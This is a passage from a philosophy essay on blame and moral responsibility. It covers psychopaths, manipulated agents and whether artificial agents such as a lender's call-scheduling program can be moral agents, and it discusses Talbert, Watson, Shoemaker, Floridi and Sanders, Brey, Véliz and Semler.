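If the dilemma succeeds against Nelkin but not against the fairness argument, much depends on what blame is. Talbert approaches this question through the emotion of resentment. On most accounts, an emotion represents its object in some way. Fear represents its object as dangerous, so fear of a rubber snake does not fit, because the snake is harmless. Resentment should likewise fit a person if what it represents about him is true.

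Talbert borrows a suggestion from the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson that resentment involves the thought that someone has "not merely been slighted but wronged". But that thought is compatible with both readings of resentment that Talbert considered in answering Nelkin, and only one of them requires that the wrongdoer could have recognised the moral reasons against what he did.

We could test the two readings by asking what happens to resentment when someone learns the facts. Someone who discovers that the snake is rubber can see at once that there was nothing to fear. A customer who discovers that the manager could never have understood why her distress mattered may find that her resentment changes into something colder, or that it doesn't change at all. Unlike in the snake case, either reaction seems understandable, so we probably can't decide between the readings from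 the emotion alone.

Talbert's fallback was that a closely related blaming emotion would fit the psychopath even if resentment, strictly speaking, did not. The dispute over resentment is more than verbal, because people who resent an injury usually want the other person to acknowledge it, and an apology from someone who cannot see what was wrong would be worth very little. Attributionists disagree about whether blame involves demanding a response. Smith thinks it always includes at least an implicit demand that the person justify himself. She reports that Scanlon, in his 2008 book *Moral Dimensions*, moved away from this idea and emphasised what an attitude means for people's relationships. Scanlon's later view fits the psychopath more easily, since a customer can have good reason to change her attitude to him whether or not he could answer her.

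### Character that somebody else has changed

If an act is blameworthy because of the attitude it expresses, it should not matter where the attitude came from. Critics find this hard to accept when the attitude comes from an injury or another person's interference. In *The Significance of Choice*, his 1986 Tanner Lectures, Scanlon had already discussed the possibility that outside forces produced a person's current state of mind and intentions only minutes earlier.

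According to Levy, Scanlon's 1998 book makes responsibility depend partly on how long a change in character lasts. If brain damage alters someone's character for a while, the new attitudes are not attributable to him. If the change is permanent and he doesn't reject the new attitudes, they are. Phineas Gage would therefore have become responsible for his dissolute ways once it was clear that they were permanent. Levy thinks this is wrong, and offers another case to show why. A neuroscientist changes a man's character for the worse by removing some brain tissue, which she keeps in her fridge. On Scanlon's view, the man was blameless if she puts the tissue back soon afterwards, because the change was temporary, but blameworthy if the tissue spoils and she can't. Yet whether the tissue spoils surely can't settle whether he deserves blame for what he did before she tried to put it back.

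An attributionist can avoid this result by dropping the appeal to permanence. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, argues that blame depends on whether the agent acts on considerations she takes to be reasons, however she came to see them that way. He contrasts this with acting on a mere urge. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being disposed to turn on any radio he saw was off, although he had no wish to hear anything and saw nothing good about its being on. Such a disposition can explain what a person does without showing what he values. Gage's injury damaged his control over his impulses, so an attributionist might excuse some of his conduct but still blame him for whatever reflected his new view of other people.

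The harder case for Talbert, which he takes from Alfred Mele, is one in which the manipulation leaves reasoning intact. Beth is a philosopher who publishes too little for her dean, so the dean has brainwashers secretly give her the values of Ann, a very productive colleague. Beth reflects on her new values and endorses them completely. Talbert adds that she then deliberately injures Ann to hold back her research, and he asks what Ann should feel. If Ann may not blame Beth, she has to regard the injury as though a wild animal had mauled her, even though a calm and reflective person decided to hurt her.

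Talbert gives two further reasons for blaming Beth. First, it would be strange if ten years went by without her doing anything that deserved praise or blame, yet it is hard to say what could make her responsible in that time, because any later review of her values would start from the ones the brainwashers gave her. Second, if a stroke had caused the same change, nobody would have wronged Beth, but other people would be dealing with the same person, so the dean's actions are a reason to blame the dean rather than to excuse her.

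Some philosophers reply that people are responsible only if they helped to form their own values. Mele describes a killer called Chuck who felt guilty about torturing animals when he was younger and deliberately trained himself to stop feeling guilty. But Talbert points out that Chuck was already attracted to that sort of life and did not choose to be. If Beth is excused because she did not choose her starting point, it is difficult to see why Chuck isn't.

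This answer makes the neuroscientist's fridge irrelevant, since her victim is responsible or not according to how he reasons now. It also implies that a man whose values someone else changed for a single afternoon would be just as blameworthy for what he did that afternoon as if the change had lasted, provided that he still reasoned normally, but many people will think that he was simply another victim. As Talbert recognises, the argument about Beth does not count against Wolf's position, since Wolf's sanity condition would allow her to hold Beth responsible if Beth can still tell right from wrong.

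### Agents with no view of the injury

The attributionist argument began with an agent who foresees that he will hurt someone, as the indifferent manager and the idealised psychopath both do. The unthinking manager did not think of the customers at all, so Talbert's argument about the psychopath does not apply to her. Smith's account may, because it holds people answerable for what they notice and for many unintentional omissions, since these generally reflect what they think is important. Smith uses this to explain why forgetting a friend's birthday can call for an apology. If the manager would have noticed at once that the calls were upsetting the lender's shareholders, her failure to notice the customers is some evidence of her priorities.

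The program has no background priorities of this kind. It can be said to treat distress as irrelevant only in the sense that its ranking doesn't vary with distress. The ranking doesn't vary with the phases of the moon either, and nobody would conclude from this that the program had judged them unimportant. The program has no representation of the injury and no wider set of values that could explain why, so nothing in it seems to amount to the judgement "your pain is no reason to stop".

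Suppose the designers now add a variable for distress, estimated from complaints, and set its weight to zero. The program produces the same schedule as before, but it now represents the harm and gives it no weight, which is how the indifferent manager decides. On Smith's account, whether this is a judgement depends on whether it makes sense to ask the program to justify the zero. The program has no reasons for the zero and cannot reconsider it. The designers presumably had reasons for choosing it, and a customer could sensibly ask them for those reasons.

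## The view that the agent is bad but cannot be held to account

Gary Watson agrees with the attributionists that a psychopath's treatment of other people expresses his own judgements and can show that he is cruel. But he doesn't think it follows that anyone can hold the psychopath to account. He drew the underlying distinction in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) and applied it to psychopaths in "The Trouble with Psychopaths" (2011).

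Criticising someone for conduct that is attributable to him means criticising him "as an adopter of ends", as Watson's 1996 essay puts it (quoted on the blog The Fourth Heaven, 2008). Watson calls this criticism aretaic, meaning that it concerns virtues and vices. In an example from Ramirez's *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility*, such criticism fits a man who stamps on someone's toes out of malice, but not an infant who knocks books onto someone's toes. Accountability requires more than attributability because other people's responses have to be fair.

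In 2011 Watson gave a reason that doesn't depend on fairness. People who hold someone to account address a moral demand to him. On Watson's view, this makes sense only if he is capable of mutual recognition, so that each side can see the other as entitled to make such demands. Talbert quotes Watson as calling psychopaths "not just dangerous but cruel" and as claiming that they lack this capacity. A demand for regard would therefore be out of place even if it put no burden on the psychopath. This avoids the difficulty Wallace had with the customer who resents a psychopath but keeps it to herself, because she is still addressing him in her head even though she barely burdens him.

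### Why Psychlops is only ferocious

Watson's Psychlops is a creature that can think only about getting tasty food. When it kills a man, its behaviour implies that his death does not matter. That is very close to "your pain is no reason to stop", from which Talbert inferred contempt.

Watson thinks Psychlops is "too simple a creature to be malicious". Its only interest in the man it wants to eat is how he tastes. Calling it "ferocious" describes its behaviour and the danger it poses, without implying that it bears him ill will. So an implied judgement that someone's death doesn't matter is not enough for malice, and Watson needs something else to explain why a human psychopath can be cruel.

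Watson relies partly on the psychopath's wider reasoning and life among other people. The psychopath can also reflect on the pain he causes and endorse it, and he can oppose other people's aims simply because they are theirs.

Some of these look like differences of degree. If Psychlops came to care about warmth as well as food, and then about shiny objects, its life would be more varied, but it would still have no attitude to the man. If it then learned that people go to the river when they are thirsty, and waited for them there, it would represent what its victims want, but only as a way of catching them. Malice seems to require more, such as spoiling the man's plans because they are his, when there is no food to gain. That looks like a difference in kind, even if a series of small improvements could lead up to it.

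But opposing someone's aims can't be sufficient for malice. A chess program works against whatever its opponent is trying to do, and nobody thinks it malicious. Unlike a spiteful human player, it cannot consider whether this is worth doing and decide that it is. Watson's view also requires that ability, which does seem to come in degrees. *Responsibility status of the psychopath* suggests that people who really cannot grasp moral reasons have wider defects of reasoning. If so, an actual psychopath may be less able than the idealised one to endorse what he does, which would make him somewhat closer to Psychlops.

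The lender's program is no closer to malice than Psychlops is. It ranks schedules by one measure, has no relationships with the customers and cannot reflect on its ranking. The designers could add paydays, past calls and the hour at which each customer usually answers, but this would only give the program more to take into account. They could also have it predict when a customer most wants to sleep and call her then, because she is likely to pay to be left alone. The program would be using her aim much as Psychlops uses the river. Even "ferocious" may be too strong, since the word suggests an appetite.

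### Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility

David Shoemaker also holds that a psychopath can be bad without being accountable, but he divides responsibility into three kinds. According to Talbert's (2016) review of Shoemaker's 2015 book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, Shoemaker starts from people who seem open to some of the usual responses and not to others, including psychopaths, some autistic people, and people with dementia or mild intellectual disabilities. Shoemaker thinks that the "will" that Strawson's reactive attitudes respond to covers a person's character, judgement and regard for others, and that different emotions respond to each.

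| Kind of responsibility | What people assess | Typical responses | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Admiration, disdain | Cares or commitments of her own |
| Answerability | Judgement | Approval, disapproval | The ability to see the case for acting otherwise |
| Accountability | Regard for others | Gratitude, anger | Enough empathy to take up another person's point of view |

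On Shoemaker's view, the psychopath is responsible only in the attributability sense. Shoemaker uses "answerability" more narrowly than Smith, who asks only whether it makes sense to demand the agent's reasons. He requires that the agent could also say why she acted as she did instead of doing something else. A psychopath who ran the call schedule could explain that dawn calls bring in money. But he couldn't weigh the customers' distress against the money, or misjudge which mattered more, because he cannot see their distress as a reason at all.

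Talbert notes that this view oddly allows people to disdain the psychopath for his cruelty but not to disapprove of his judgement that other people's interests don't matter. When most of us call someone cruel, we disapprove of him partly for judging that way. Shoemaker could reply that he is distinguishing between emotions and doesn't mind what people call them.

Two kinds of responsibility would be enough to describe the psychopath, so other people provide better evidence for the threefold division. Shoemaker argues that an adult with a mild intellectual disability may be poor at moral judgement but quite able to feel what she has done to someone. Anger at her may then be fitting even if criticism of her judgement is not. He suggests that some autistic people are the opposite: they can compare reasons well but have difficulty with empathy.

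At the lender, the ordinary indifferent manager is responsible in all three ways. She doesn't consider morality, but she could have seen the reasons for a gentler schedule and imagined getting the calls. The unthinking manager could have done both too. Shoemaker would allow anger at the unthinking manager even if one careless morning revealed nothing about her character, because he thinks a person can slight others on a whim. Watson, as Ramirez presents him, thinks accountability requires attributability, so he would first have to show that the carelessness was really hers. The program is not responsible in any of the three ways. Animals and very young children may lack a character in Shoemaker's sense, and there is less reason to think the program has one.

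Shoemaker's reason for ruling out anger at the psychopath resembles Watson's. He means anger that is meant to make the other person appreciate what he did, which a psychopath cannot do. Talbert objects that people are angry with the dead, and with committed torturers and Mafiosi whom they have no hope of getting through to. People don't expect a conversation in these cases, so perhaps their anger isn't an attempt to start one.

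Shoemaker can answer that the Mafioso may still have a dormant capacity for empathy, and that the dead once had one. Someone might write an angry letter to her dead father without imagining that he will read it. The letter makes sense because he was the sort of person who could have understood it. An angry letter to a storm wouldn't make sense in this way. The psychopath is somewhere in between, since he could read such a letter and understand all of it except why it should matter to him. Calling a letter to him unintelligible seems too strong, though it could not serve its usual purpose.

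### Already blame, or not even cruelty

These three claims cannot all be true:

- The psychopath is cruel.
- Nobody can hold the psychopath accountable for what he does.
- Anyone who is cruel is accountable for it.

Scanlon, Smith and Talbert argue that the psychopath is accountable because he is cruel. Nelkin denies that he is cruel. Watson accepts that he is cruel but denies that this makes him accountable, so both sides object to Watson's view.

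Attributionists object that someone who judges a person cruel is already blaming him. Robert Adams similarly found unspoken blame in the belief that a man is thoroughly selfish. Macnamara, in *Holding others responsible*, counts what she calls deep moral appraisal as one way of holding a person responsible, alongside accountability. Watson can concede much of this, since he himself speaks of "aretaic blame", which he takes to be less serious than the kind that goes with accountability. The remaining disagreement is whether a judgement of cruelty always includes a demand. It doesn't seem to, since a customer could decide that the manager is cruel and take her business elsewhere without wanting him to justify himself or caring whether he could.

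Smith thinks that anyone who is cruel or cowardly is answerable for it, in her sense of the word. She and Shoemaker disagree about a mother who cannot stop caring about her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker says that the caring reveals who the mother is but rests on no reasons she could be asked to defend, so it is attributable to her without her being answerable for it. Smith replies that the mother probably wouldn't feel this way if she had given the boy up at birth, which suggests that their shared history gives her reasons for caring. Smith admits that she cannot prove this.

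Her other argument is that Shoemaker's 2011 account is too broad. On that account, a trait is attributable to someone if it is central to her motivation and helps to explain her attitudes. Obsessive-compulsive disorder can meet both conditions, and it affects how others deal with her, but most people don't hold her responsible for it. This is a good objection to a test that relies on explanation alone. By the time of his book, Shoemaker excluded compulsive behaviour that doesn't reflect what a person cares about. Watson's psychopath also differs from someone who compulsively washes her hands and wishes she could stop, because he endorses what he does.

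Nelkin's objection is harder to answer. She accepts that an agent can be bad without being accountable, but she thinks that none of the abilities on Watson's list supplies the moral understanding that cruelty requires. If Psychlops is merely ferocious, it is unclear why more practical intelligence would make it cruel.

Watson's best answer is that a psychopath can oppose someone's aims because they are hers. He can do this without understanding that she has a moral claim on him, yet it is clearly an attitude toward her, and Psychlops has nothing like it. If the malicious manager were a psychopath, she would have this attitude, and "cruel" seems the right word for her.

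The answer works less well for a psychopath who makes the calls only for the money. He has no wish to upset the customers and would be just as happy if they slept through the night and paid. He treats their distress much as Psychlops treats the man's death, though he knows far more about it. Watson could still call him callous, because he understands what he is doing to people and carries on. But that criticism relies on what the psychopath knows and how well he reasons, and Nelkin thinks neither is enough. So Watson has a stronger case about malicious psychopaths than about indifferent ones.

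### Responses to a bad agent

On Watson's view, someone who calls the psychopathic manager unethical can mean that he is a bad agent, but not that he is a fitting target of resentment. It is less clear whether she can mean that his act was wrong. If it makes no sense to hold him to moral requirements, perhaps none applies to him, and so he breaks none. Watson could reply that a requirement may apply to someone even though it makes no sense to hold him to it, but he would then need to explain what makes it apply. The customers can say that the calls are cruel without settling whether moral requirements apply to the manager.

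Ramirez argues that contempt, hatred and disgust can still fit a psychopath because they respond to how little he values other people, whether or not he understands that this is a moral failing. Ramirez calls this a non-moral form of accountability, using the term more widely than Watson does. He compares the psychopath to an atheist who works on her community's holy day. Her neighbours can't fairly damn her, since she doesn't have the right grasp of damnation, but he thinks contempt may be appropriate.

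The comparison does not help him much. If there are no divine reasons to rest, she has done nothing contemptible, however strongly her neighbours feel about it. Contempt for the psychopath is easier to defend because other people's pain does matter. Excusing psychopaths on grounds of fairness raises another problem. Most people would probably rather be resented than despised, so if it is unfair to resent a psychopath, it is hard to see why contempt would be fair. Watson's 2011 argument avoids this problem because contempt, unlike resentment, doesn't require the psychopath to recognise anything.

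People can also avoid a bad agent or restrain him. The customers can change lenders, and the lender can take the psychopath off the phone list. These measures protect people whether or not he deserves blame. Punishment is more controversial. Shoemaker thinks that a psychopath can be criminally responsible without being morally responsible, because he can learn what the law forbids and obey it to stay out of prison. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, doubts this because psychopaths tend to be reckless with their own futures too, so the threat of prison may not move them enough. He sketches the opposite view, that it is unjust to punish psychopaths for what they could not avoid, but not unjust to judge their characters bad.

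Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, on The Brains Blog, thinks courts should find psychopaths not guilty by reason of insanity, or on some similar ground, and confine them in secure institutions for management and treatment. Ruble (2015), in *Responsibility, Blame and the Psychopath*, thinks psychopaths probably have enough agency to be responsible, and objects to isolating them and detaining them indefinitely. He warns that treating people as beyond blame can disrespect them, and he looks for ways to hold them responsible without resentment. Even someone who accepts Watson's argument has reason to take this warning seriously, because a person wrongly classed as incapable of recognising others loses the chance to answer for himself.

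There is no comparable risk with the lender's program. Disdain doesn't fit the program because it has no character, but the lender can cap its calls at two a week or switch it off.

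## The view that conduct alone can make an agent good or evil

Wallace, Talbert and Watson disagree about psychopaths, but they all base their answers on what the agent can grasp or how he judges. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders look instead at what the agent does. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) proposes a "mind-less morality", in which something can be a moral agent, and a good or evil one, without free will, mental states or responsibility. They are mainly interested in software, but they also apply the theory to animals and organisations. If they are right, the lender's program could be evil even though it has no attitude to the customers.

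### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders think that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction used to describe it. A level of abstraction is a set of observables, which are variables that each represent a feature of the thing and have a known range of values. A mechanic might describe a car by the state of its engine and bodywork, and an insurer by its running costs and market value. Both descriptions can be accurate, though each leaves out what the other includes.

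At a given level, something is an agent if it meets three criteria:

- Interactivity: it responds to its surroundings by changing its state, and it can affect them.
- Autonomy: it can also change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Floridi restated the theory in a later chapter, *Artificial agents and their moral nature* (2014), which uses a machine called Menace to show how much the third criterion depends on the level. Menace, which Donald Michie described in 1961, plays noughts and crosses with matchboxes and beads. It has about 300 boxes, one for each possible position, and the beads in each box stand for the moves available there. An operator chooses each move by picking a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads picked during the game, and if it draws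 or wins, the operator adds more of the same kinds, so that after enough games it never loses.

Someone who watches a single game sees no learning, so at that level Menace isn't adaptive and isn't an agent. Over a tournament its play visibly improves, so it counts as an agent. But someone who can look inside the boxes sees only a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, so at that level Menace is again neither adaptive nor an agent.

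The same is true of the lender's program if it revises its forecasts every night according to who has paid. A customer who sees only the calls would find that its habits change with experience, and could describe it as an agent. Its programmers can read the rule that revises the forecasts, so at their level it is not an agent. If the program never learned, it would fail the test at both levels. The lender itself may pass, since Floridi counts an organisation as an agent if it adapts its strategies.

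A moral agent must also be capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. Floridi imagines a security camera that records two agents looking after a hospital patient. Both take in information, make flexible decisions and learn from earlier treatments. In one scenario an agent kills the patient, and in the other an agent cures her. One agent is human and the other is a machine, but the recording doesn't show which is which. Floridi concludes that both are moral agents.

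This shows that we can't use the camera's footage to tell them apart, but perhaps we need to know more than a camera can record. Someone who sees only the lender's call log can't tell the malicious manager from the unthinking one either. Floridi answers that we first ask only whether an agent was a source of good or evil. What it meant to do matters at a second stage, when we ask whether it was responsible.

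### The threshold

Floridi and Sanders define good and evil agents by a threshold. Their threshold function combines the values of all the observables at the chosen level into a single number. People then agree on a tolerance, the highest number they will accept. An agent is good if all its actions stay within the tolerance and evil if any action exceeds it.

For the lender's program, suppose the observables are the number of calls a customer gets in a week, *c*, and the number of those calls made before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m., *u*. The threshold function could be *c* + 2*u*, so that each call at those hours counts three times as much as an ordinary one. Let the tolerance be 10. A customer who gets eight calls, all in the daytime, scores 8, which is acceptable. Another customer gets six calls, three of them before 8 a.m., so her score is 6 + (2 × 3) = 12, which is over the tolerance and makes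 the program evil.

This calculation doesn't need a variable for distress. The score would still have been 12 if any of the three managers had chosen the schedule. By this measure, the malicious manager is no worse than the program, and whatever makes her worse has to be considered when we ask about responsibility.

One bad week for one customer is enough to make the program evil, which seems harsh. If the lender has 10,000 customers and only 40 of them score above 10, most people would call the program faulty before they called it evil. The same rule would make a person evil for a single cruel act. In his chapter, Floridi suggests that it would be more realistic to judge an email filter by the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly than to condemn it for a single mistake. If the lender's program were allowed to exceed the limit for up to 1% of customers, it would still be a good agent with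 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%, over the limit.

Floridi and Sanders gave a more cautious account in *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics* (2001), three years before they proposed the threshold. They call an action evil if it does, or can do, severe and unnecessary damage to whatever it affects. An agent is evil only derivatively, when most of its actions or intentional states are evil. They saw that "most" is hard to apply because an agent's possible actions may be endless, so one has to pick a period of time or predict what the agent will do next. The threshold avoids this problem, but it makes a single act decisive unless it includes a percentage.

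### Accountable without being responsible

Floridi and Sanders say that an agent is accountable for a good or an evil if it is the source. Watson's sense of accountability is closer to what they call responsibility, which also requires the right intentional states and makes praise and blame appropriate. The lender's program could be accountable in their sense, but not responsible.

In his chapter, Floridi illustrates the distinction with Oedipus, who tried not to kill his father and did not mean to marry his mother. Floridi thinks Oedipus was the source of those evils but not responsible for them. A search-and-rescue dog may save a life, even though the search is only a game to the dog. Parents evaluate what small children do before the children are old enough to be responsible for it.

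These examples show that people can evaluate conduct, and trace it to someone, without blaming anybody. They give less support to the idea that every source of such conduct is a moral agent. Oedipus could understand what he had done, and was horrified by it. Parents correct a small child partly because she will one day understand. The dog is the best comparison for the program, and people who are grateful to the dog probably do not think it acted morally.

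Floridi agrees that it would be ridiculous to blame an evil program, but he proposes three kinds of censure for one, modelled on those that societies use on people.

| Censure of people | Censure of programs |
|---|---|
| Mild social disapproval, to change behaviour | Monitoring and repair |
| Isolation | Disconnection from the network |
| Capital punishment | Deletion without a backup |

He notes that antivirus software already does much the same to infected files, and says that re-engineering a program is no more a punishment than raising a river's banks to prevent a flood. This is very close to Strawson's objective attitude. Floridi and Sanders therefore agree with Watson, and even with Wallace, about how to treat the lender's program, but not about whether to call it a moral agent.

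Floridi thinks that calling a program a moral agent has practical advantages. Large teams write software, often from components whose origin nobody has checked, and the result may do things that no individual foresaw. If a program can be the source of an evil, people can identify and correct the program without first finding a human to blame.

### Choosing the level and the limit

Whether the program was judged good or evil depended on several numbers that somebody had to choose. If calls at unsocial hours counted only twice as much as others, the customer with three dawn calls would score 9 instead of 12, and the program would be judged good, although it had made the same calls. Floridi accepts that people use ethical judgement to set the tolerance. But then whether the agent is evil depends on a moral standard it had no part in choosing, as well as on its conduct.

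That is not a serious problem by itself. Doctors decide what temperature counts as a fever, and a patient can still really have one. People also judge one another by standards that the other person may not share. Floridi and Sanders need only say that some thresholds are better than others, and that a good one reflects how calls at dawn affect people. Most of the moral judgment then goes into choosing the threshold, which the program cannot do.

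The choice of level causes more trouble because it determines whether there is an agent at all. Floridi denies that this makes agency a matter of taste, because we can compare levels by how informative and coherent they are and how much they explain. He thinks a level that hides the code suits commercial software, whose users can't see the code, and that a level showing the whole system suited early software, whose users could read it. But this implies that the lender could stop its program from being an evil agent by publishing the code, which can't be right if the customers keep getting the same calls.

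Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use levels of abstraction to argue against Floridi and Sanders. They distinguish the user's view of a program from the designer's, and imagine that a table controls what the program does. If the program cannot modify the table, the designer can see a difference between the program and a human being that a user may miss. They conclude that such a program is not a moral agent. They also think its designer is fully responsible for what it does, and remains strongly responsible even if the program can rewrite the whole table.

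Floridi and Sanders could reply that the designer's view has no special authority. A neuroscientist with a complete account of a person's brain might see only fixed rules too, and the person would still be a moral agent. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that fixed rules rule out agency. But we have reasons to call the person a moral agent that don't depend on our ignorance of her brain, such as her ability to consider whether she ought to do something. The three criteria omit such reasons, so they can't explain why she still counts as a moral agent when examined closely and Menace does not.

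### Evil, dangerous or merely relevant

"Evil" is a strong word for a program that rings people too early. The chapter also calls a version of Menace, sold as a computer game, unethical if it loses at noughts and crosses after it has had enough time to learn, because players would find it too easy and the game might fail in the market. Such a loss may hurt sales, but it isn't unethical in any sense that would worry most people.

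Floridi and Sanders distinguish evil from mere danger by their criteria for agency, which an earthquake fails. It isn't obvious that these criteria mark a moral difference. A strain of bacteria reacts to an antibiotic, changes by itself and, over generations, comes to respond differently to the drug. At a suitable level of abstraction it seems to be interactive, autonomous and adaptive, as the criteria require, and it can kill people. Doctors have good reason to treat it differently from an earthquake, because it will adapt to their treatments, but that makes it harder to deal with, not wicked. The theory would also make Watson's Psychlops evil, though Watson was willing to call it only ferocious.

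"Dangerous" doesn't cover everything either. *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey, 2014) describes a computer network that gives extra bandwidth to some users at random. This network is less just than one that treats everyone equally, although it may put nobody in danger. Moral words are therefore useful for describing what a machine brings about, and the disagreement is over whether they also describe the machine.

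Brey thinks that artefacts are not moral agents. He says that moral agents, on the standard conception, can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, are expected by others to meet moral standards, and are responsible for what they do. Artefacts meet none of these conditions, but they can still affect how people behave and how well things turn out. Brey calls anything with such a role in a social or material arrangement a moral factor. The category includes people, animals, organisations and natural objects as well as artefacts.

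Brey is arguing mainly against the view that even a speed bump can be a moral agent, which is broader than Floridi and Sanders's view. Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson defended a version of it in 2004. According to Brey, they compared a speed bump with a pothole. Both slow cars down, but a designer intended the bump to do so, and they thought this gave it a kind of intentionality that the pothole lacks. They still held the people who gave it that intentionality responsible for the results. In the title of a 2006 paper, Johnson called computer systems "moral entities but not moral agents", a position much closer to Brey's.

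Brey proposes to judge a concept by whether it brings out something important without hiding something else that matters. Calling a program an "evil agent" brings out that it can do serious harm that nobody in particular intended. But the term puts the program in the same class as the malicious manager, and hides the fact that one could ask her to stop for the customers' sake. "Moral factor" brings out the harm without hiding this difference. The term covers nearly everything, though, from a river to a judge, so one still has to say what kind of factor the program is, perhaps "a harmful program that no one can reason with."

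### Machines that are good because of how they are built

If a machine can be good without considering morality, perhaps it can be bad in the same way. In 2006 the philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent, which Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, summarises roughly as follows:

- Ethical impact agents do things that have ethical consequences.
- Implicit ethical agents behave well because their designers had ethics in mind. A cash machine is an example.
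- Explicit ethical agents can identify ethical problems and work out what to do about them.
- Full ethical agents can do this too, and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, follow Moor in saying that an agent implicitly meets an expectation if it cannot violate it. Suppose the lender's programmers limit the program to two calls a week, none before nine. The program still has no representation of distress and still selects whatever brings in the most money, but it can no longer harass anyone in the old way, and to that extent it is good.

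Dyrkolbotn and colleagues argue that a machine may calculate which action has the best total from a table of numbers, one for each outcome, and still be only an implicit ethical agent, because it does not reason about whether the numbers measure anything worth caring about. A person who tries to work out what would do the most good is closer to explicit ethical agency than this machine, even if the person always miscalculates and the machine never does. Giving the machine a variable for distress, with a large negative weight, would not necessarily change what kind of agent it is.

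The obvious bad counterpart is a program that cannot behave well. If its designers required it to call every customer at least ten times a week, with half the calls at dawn, it would harass people as reliably as the limited version left them alone. But people who trust a cash machine don't usually think it is honest, even though it never cheats them. If calling the cash machine "good" means only that it is safe, calling the harassing program "bad" should mean only that it is unsafe, not that it is cruel.

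Similarly, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues say that a toaster that electrocutes its owner has malfunctioned, not attempted murder. The comparison doesn't quite fit the lender's program, which works exactly as its designers specified. A toaster built to electrocute people would not be malfunctioning either. It would be like a booby trap, and we would look for the malice in whoever set it.

The two counterparts also differ in how they come about. The program with the limit is safe because somebody thought about the customers, but a program can harm customers without anyone having thought about harming them. No rule required the original program to call at dawn. It did so because the calls brought in money and nothing ruled them out. So the usual counterpart of a machine designed to be good is probably one whose designers never considered whether it might do harm, rather than one designed to be bad.

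### Véliz's moral zombies

Carissa Véliz argues that no program of this kind, however well it behaves, is a moral agent. She starts from the zombies of philosophy of mind, imaginary creatures physically identical to human beings that behave exactly as we do but have no experiences. A moral zombie could give to charity or betray a friend without feeling pity or guilt. We can easily imagine one doing good or harm, but Véliz thinks we can't make sense of it as a moral agent.

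1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. A consideration is a reason for an agent only if it matters to the agent.
3. Nothing matters to a being that cannot feel anything.
4. So a being that cannot feel anything cannot act for moral reasons, and is not a moral agent.

Suppose a robot sees a woman struggling with her shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz says that the woman's difficulty is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason, because the robot has no desire to help and no idea what aching arms feel like. At most, its values would be a list of items with numbers attached. She applies the same argument to programs that find customers for expensive, low-quality US colleges by looking for people in the poorest postcodes who have clicked on payday loan advertisements. These programs cannot wonder whether they are preying on people or decide to do more ethical work.

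She also says that one can't persuade a program with good reasons, only reprogram it. This fits the lender's program but is less clearly true of language models, which can change what they do when a user gives them an argument. Her case therefore depends mainly on the third step, about feeling.

If Véliz is right, Floridi and Sanders cannot separate being the source of an evil from being responsible for it. She thinks that calling something a moral agent already implies that we can evaluate it as responsible. She also fears that calling programs moral agents would let the people who design and use them escape responsibility. Floridi and Sanders could reply to her second point that a program and its designer can both be sources of the same evil.

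Véliz does not think that feeling is enough for moral agency. Psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, but she says their intelligence does not enable them to appreciate morality, because they lack moral emotions. So even if the third step is true, the capacity to feel leaves much of moral agency unexplained.

### Semler's reply

Semler argues that a being with no experiences could have all four capacities she thinks moral agency requires. The first is the capacity to act, which in the relevant sense involves beliefs, desires and intentions. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and neither, usually, does wanting a pen to write on a whiteboard. On the view she prefers, something is a desire because of the way it combines with beliefs to produce action.

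The second capacity is having moral concepts, such as wrongness, and other concepts that moral reasoning uses, such as pain. A being that had never felt pain would lack part of the concept of pain. But it could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler points out that we don't use our own experience of pain when we think about someone else's either. She thinks this partial concept is enough for the being to know its obligations.

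Third, it must respond to moral reasons. It has to notice what is morally relevant, count it for or against an action, and be able to change its decision as a result. Semler imagines a man who can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would injure nobody. He can notice that the bystander would be hurt and treat that as a reason to take the slower route, and neither step seems to depend on a feeling. Against Véliz, Semler says that people often feel moved by a reason but can also follow one when they feel nothing, or when their feelings favor the opposite choice.

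The fourth capacity, moral understanding, poses the most difficulty for Véliz. It includes being able to explain why something is wrong and apply that explanation to a new case. Véliz allows that nobody needs to have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. She requires only some experience of pleasure and pain to build on. Semler doubts that moral understanding comes from this experience. Having been sad is not enough to understand depression, and we can see why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though we have no idea what its suffering is like.

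The people in these examples have all felt something, so the examples can't show that a being with no feelings at all would understand. Semler admits this and calls her claim about understanding partly speculative, because no such being exists. She puts the question more directly by imagining a zombie that has hurt someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers to compensate the victim, but doesn't know what being hurt is like. She asks why that one gap should excuse it.

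Véliz would answer that the zombie doesn't care about the victim and only produces the right words. Whether she is right depends on what caring is. Véliz calls her position Humean because she thinks only sentiments can move someone to act morally. Semler's preferred account of desire is also called Humean, but it defines desires by what they do, not by how they feel. If a lasting disposition to protect someone for her own sake is enough for caring, the zombie may care. Semler seems right that Véliz needs to explain what the feeling adds beyond its usual role of making people notice and respond to others. But nobody has yet shown that something else could fill that role completely.

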